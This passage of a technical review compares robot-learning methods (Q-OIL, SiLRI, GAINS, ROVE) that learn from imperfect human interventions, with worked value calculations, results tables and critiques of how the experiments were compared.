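Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated person from this finding. The simulated person is more likely to intervene when the reference value has changed by less than a threshold over a set number of steps. On held-out data, this rule found 61% of the real interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on single actions and 8% for random guessing. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real. The best-fitting threshold was −0.158 over nine steps, on a scale from about 0 to 1, so the rule mainly detects setbacks and would miss a robot that merely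 stalls.

People are also inconsistent about timing. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Timing may be different in live supervision, because these operators had already seen the videos and had no robot to control. But a method that penalises the step just before a takeover could easily penalise the wrong action.

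### Keeping credit away from the mistake

Q-OIL treats a correction as an action worth trying, without assuming it is right. It adds a small bonus b to the reward on every step that a person controls. This raises the value of the person's actions, so the robot tries similar ones and then learns from the task reward whether they work.

With a single critic, the bonus would also reward the mistake that caused the takeover. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics with different targets:

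task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the task policy's next action, and b is zero when the robot is in control. The policy favours actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. However, both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus.

Suppose the bonus is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot has not yet earned any task reward. It makes a mistake, and a person takes over on the next step. If the policy would now repeat her correction, the values are as follows.

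| Action | Single critic | Two critics |
|---|---|---|
| Person's correction | 1 | 1 |
| Robot's mistake just before it | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

The problem grows with the length of the takeover. If the person stays in control for ten steps, a single critic gives a value of 6.5 to her first action and 5.9 to the robot's mistake. The robot would then have the same incentive to provoke a rescue as the car that drives toward the cliff. With two critics, the values are still 1 and 0.

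For most tasks, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a much smaller bonus of 0.025 with a discount factor of 0.99. A 40-step takeover would still add 0.83 to a single critic's value estimate, almost as much as the reward of 1 for finishing the task. In simulation, the success rate with a single critic fell as the bonus rose, but with two critics it stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

The researchers argue that the bonus fades by itself because people intervene less as the robot improves, so a smaller share of samples contains it. The fading may be slow. If a person controls 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 10,000, the share of samples with a bonus falls only from 20% to 10%. An action that only the person took in a given state also keeps its full bonus there. The bonus's small size probably protects the final policy more than the fading does. Q-OIL also has a weak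 cloning term whose weight stays fixed during training.

### Q-OIL's results by task

Teegavarapu and colleagues first compared Q-OIL with other methods on three simulated tasks: lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. A simulated person supplied the interventions. Q-OIL succeeded more often and learned faster than the other methods, and its lead was largest when the corrections were worst. When the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, cloning them worked about as well as Q-OIL.

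Four people then supervised the block and can tasks, with 48 runs over six methods. Q-OIL again did best and needed fewer interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 steps for the block and 12,000 for the can. This suggests that they learn slowly, but it doesn't show how well they would do with more time.

On a physical Franka arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The paper reports success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Each evaluation had only 10 to 20 episodes.

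The last two tasks used a two-armed robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model. The model stayed fixed while a small network learned to adjust the model's actions. The baseline, BC+RL, combined reinforcement learning with behavior cloning of the corrections, so it differed from Q-OIL mainly in lacking the bonus.

| Task | Episodes | Success, BC+RL | Success, Q-OIL | Human control, BC+RL | Human control, Q-OIL |
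|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The difference on the bottle task is too large to be explained by the choice of evaluation episodes, but it could still come from a lucky training run, since the results seem to come from one run per method. The difference on the pouring task, seven successes against three, could easily be chance.

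### Trusting people where they are consistent

SiLRI, a method Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that a person is reliable where they act consistently. In 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, people picked up the knot in similar ways but varied much more in movements that needed precision. SiLRI therefore keeps the robot's actions close to the person's in states where the person acts consistently, and gives the robot more freedom where the person's actions vary.

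A network β learns to predict the person's average action in each state and its standard deviation σ. Training then minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1)

where π(s) is the robot's action and λ(s) is a weight that a further network learns for each state. If λ is 3, imitation gets three-quarters of the total weight and the Q-value gets one quarter. If λ is 0, only the Q-value counts.

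The imitation weight λ rises when the squared distance between the robot's action and the person's average action exceeds a limit of 6σ + 0.1, and falls when the squared distance is below that limit. For example, a squared distance of 0.8 raises λ where the person is consistent (σ = 0.05, so the limit is 0.4) but lowers it where the person is less consistent (σ = 0.2, so the limit is 1.3). In the cabinet task, the average weight rose above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3, so the emphasis shifted from imitation to the Q-value.

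Consistency is an imperfect sign of quality. A person may make the same mistake every time, and SiLRI would then keep the robot's actions close to that mistake. She may also vary between two good methods, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The average action could then be poor, although the large σ would let the robot depart from it.

Zhao and colleagues trained robots on eight physical tasks. On the cabinet-opening task, SiLRI reached about 90% success after 15 minutes, and HIL-SERL took about 20 minutes longer. The researchers also moved objects during some trials to test whether the policies could recover. The table gives success rates with and without these disturbances, over 15 trials each. HG-DAgger only clones the person's demonstrations and corrections, while ConRFT fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with both cloning and Q-learning.

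| Method | Close a bin | Push a T-shaped block | Hang a knot | Pick up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% → 7% | 53% → 27% | 53% → 27% | 87% → 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% → 33% | 27% → 20% | 0% → 0% | 47% → 27% |
| ConRFT | 100% → 47% | 47% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 87% → 60% |
| SiLRI | 100% → 93% | 67% → 47% | 100% → 53% | 87% → 80% |

HG-DAgger's results show the risk of cloning every correction. It did well early in training, but its success rate on the knot task later fell to 40% as it trained on more poor corrections, while SiLRI's stayed at 100%.

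Tests on the bin task suggest that the adjustable weight matters. With a constant weight of 0.5, the robot learned just as quickly at first but got worse as it received more poor corrections. Without any imitation, it reached similar performance about 13 minutes later.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push the block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. After nearly an hour of training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time and HG-DAgger 63%, and the gap between operators was wider for HG-DAgger. The comparison used only one training run for each operator and method.

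A written procedure required the operators to complete the first few episodes themselves, let the robot explore after its first serious deviation, and intervene earlier if it repeated the deviation. Zhao and colleagues introduced these rules because badly timed interventions slowed learning, especially for HIL-SERL and ConRFT. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of clumsy corrections than about the effects of badly timed ones.

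### Allowing for inconsistent timing

GAINS (2026) is designed for people who step in at different moments in similar situations. Like RLIF, it gives a penalty of 1 on the step before a takeover, but it also gives a reward of 10 for success. The same action may therefore lead to a success on one occasion and a penalty on another, depending on when the person takes over.

An ordinary critic learns only an action's average outcome. Each of GAINS's two critics outputs 25 values for every action, ranging from the action's worst likely outcomes to its best. Suppose a quick push of a box is equally likely to be worth 8 or −1, while a slow push is always worth 3. The quick push averages 3.5, so an ordinary critic gives it the higher value.

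To choose an action, GAINS samples several candidates from the policy and compares the average of each one's lower outcomes. If it averages the lower half, the quick push scores −1 and the slow push scores 3, so the robot pushes slowly. It also discards the highest values when it computes its training targets, to counter the overestimation that Double DQN addresses.

This caution limits the damage from a bad correction only indirectly. The robot avoids actions that sometimes lead to takeovers, but its critic does not distinguish necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones. If a nervous operator often interrupts a good manoeuvre, a robot using GAINS may avoid it more than one using an ordinary critic would. Too much caution also slowed learning. When picking up a cube, a robot that considered only the worst 10% of outcomes had a success rate 10% lower after 4,000 steps than one that considered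 the worst 70%.

GAINS outperformed other methods most clearly on two of the four simulated tasks, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. It reached 94% success on the box task, and the paper puts its lead at 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL, apparently in percentage points. AWAC, which imitates actions in proportion to their estimated advantage, did about as well as GAINS on two easier tasks. Within 35 to 60 minutes on a physical robot, GAINS passed 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB connector.

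Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success on the box task by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. Replacing the range of outcomes with a single value also reduced success. These tests support the design, but outcomes can vary for reasons other than timing, such as whether the robot happens to reach the goal. No experiment measured the effect of making a person's timing more or less consistent.

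The simulated corrections were also unusually good. People decided when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the actions. For boxes and rope, Zhang and colleagues trained these policies with GAINS itself, using more detailed rewards. GAINS may have had an advantage on these two tasks, where it did best, because the corrections came from the same kind of learner.

### Leaving out the clumsy start

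Corrections are even harder on a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot's body and hands with her own movements. When she takes over, the robot is usually close to failure and its pose does not quite match hers. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the robot's hands back before making progress.

ROVE assumes that this adjustment period is unreliable and that the recovery afterwards is mostly useful. It divides each episode into the robot's attempt, the adjustment and the recovery. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and the end of the adjustment carries a penalty of 500, the same as a failure. If the recovery takes another 60 steps, states early in the recovery are worth about −60, while states just before the recovery are worth about −560. The critic therefore learns to value both the failing attempt and the adjustment almost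 as low as failure.

Recoveries vary in quality too, so ROVE leans towards the better ones. Its critic gives a weight of 0.7 to errors where the outcome was better than predicted and 0.3 to errors where it was worse. If half the recordings from a state lead to a value of −100 and half to −300, an ordinary critic learns the average, −200. ROVE's learns −160, because

0.7 × (−100 + 160) = 0.3 × (−160 + 300)

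ROVE makes optimistic estimates and GAINS makes pessimistic ones, but they use these estimates for different purposes. GAINS chooses what a robot should try next, when a bad outcome may cause harm, while ROVE uses existing recordings to estimate what a robot could achieve.

ROVE then compares the value before and after each run of 16 actions. If the value rises from −100 to −70, the advantage is −16 − 70 + 100 = 14. If the operator hesitates and the value stays at −100, the advantage is −16. The 30% of runs with the highest advantage get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one. A vision-language-action model learns from all the runs, with the label as an extra input. When the model controls the robot, ROVE steers its output towards the positive label.

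ROVE's critic evaluates states, not actions, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The researchers recorded 180 videos per task, half of them failures.

Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster. These gains amount to seven more successes in 20 trials and nine more in 30. HG-DAgger, which cloned all the corrections, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations. This is some of the clearest evidence that poor corrections can do harm.

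The researchers also tested placing the penalty at the start of the takeover, so that the critic treats the adjustment as part of the recovery. Success on the whiteboard fell from 80% to 50%, but they had also lengthened the runs of actions from 16 to 50, which alone lowered success to 65%. The remaining drop of 15 percentage points, or three episodes out of 20, is weak evidence that the timing of the penalty matters.

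### Why the results do not rank the methods

SiLRI, GAINS and ROVE were never tested against one another or against Q-OIL. Their experiments also differ in who supplied the corrections and which methods they used for comparison.

| Method | Tasks | Source of corrections | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-OIL | 3 simulated, 5 physical | Simulated person and real people | HIL-SERL, RLIF, HG-DAgger, BC+RL |
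| SiLRI | 8 physical | People following a written procedure | HIL-SERL, ConRFT, HG-DAgger |
| GAINS | 4 simulated, 2 physical | Trained policies in simulation, people on robots | RLIF, HIL-SERL, AWAC |
| ROVE | 2 physical, humanoid | People using motion capture | HG-DAgger, RECAP |

HIL-SERL appears in three of the four rows, but its results depend too much on the test conditions for it to be a reliable common baseline. Deng and colleagues measured an average success rate of 81% for HIL-SERL in their tests of UniIntervene, while Zhao and colleagues measured rates from 0% to 93%. Zhao and colleagues let objects and the arm move over distances of up to 30 cm, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and they note that HIL-SERL needs a restricted space to learn efficiently. A large lead over HIL-SERL may therefore be partly due to a task that doesn't suit HIL-SERL.

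The comparison with RLIF has a similar problem, because Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF task rewards that the original method does not use. This made the comparison with GAINS fairer but changed what they were testing. ROVE's closest competitor, RECAP, uses the same labels for the adjustment period but treats everything the person does afterwards as good. Comparing the two therefore tests ROVE's critic and its treatment of recoveries, but not the effect of excluding the adjustment period.

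SiLRI and GAINS both learned to insert a USB connector with a Franka arm, which is the closest thing to a shared test. The two methods come from the same robotics centre in Beijing and have several researchers in common, but the GAINS experiments do not include SiLRI. A method that finishes more tasks with less human help may still cause more damage, but of the four papers, only GAINS counted safety violations.

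A common test would take less effort with the simulated person from the Q-OIL study. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with it as with real participants, although the relative order of HIL-SERL and RLIF means little because both failed to learn. The simulated person would need to start its takeovers clumsily to test ROVE's main assumption and vary its reaction times to test GAINS's.
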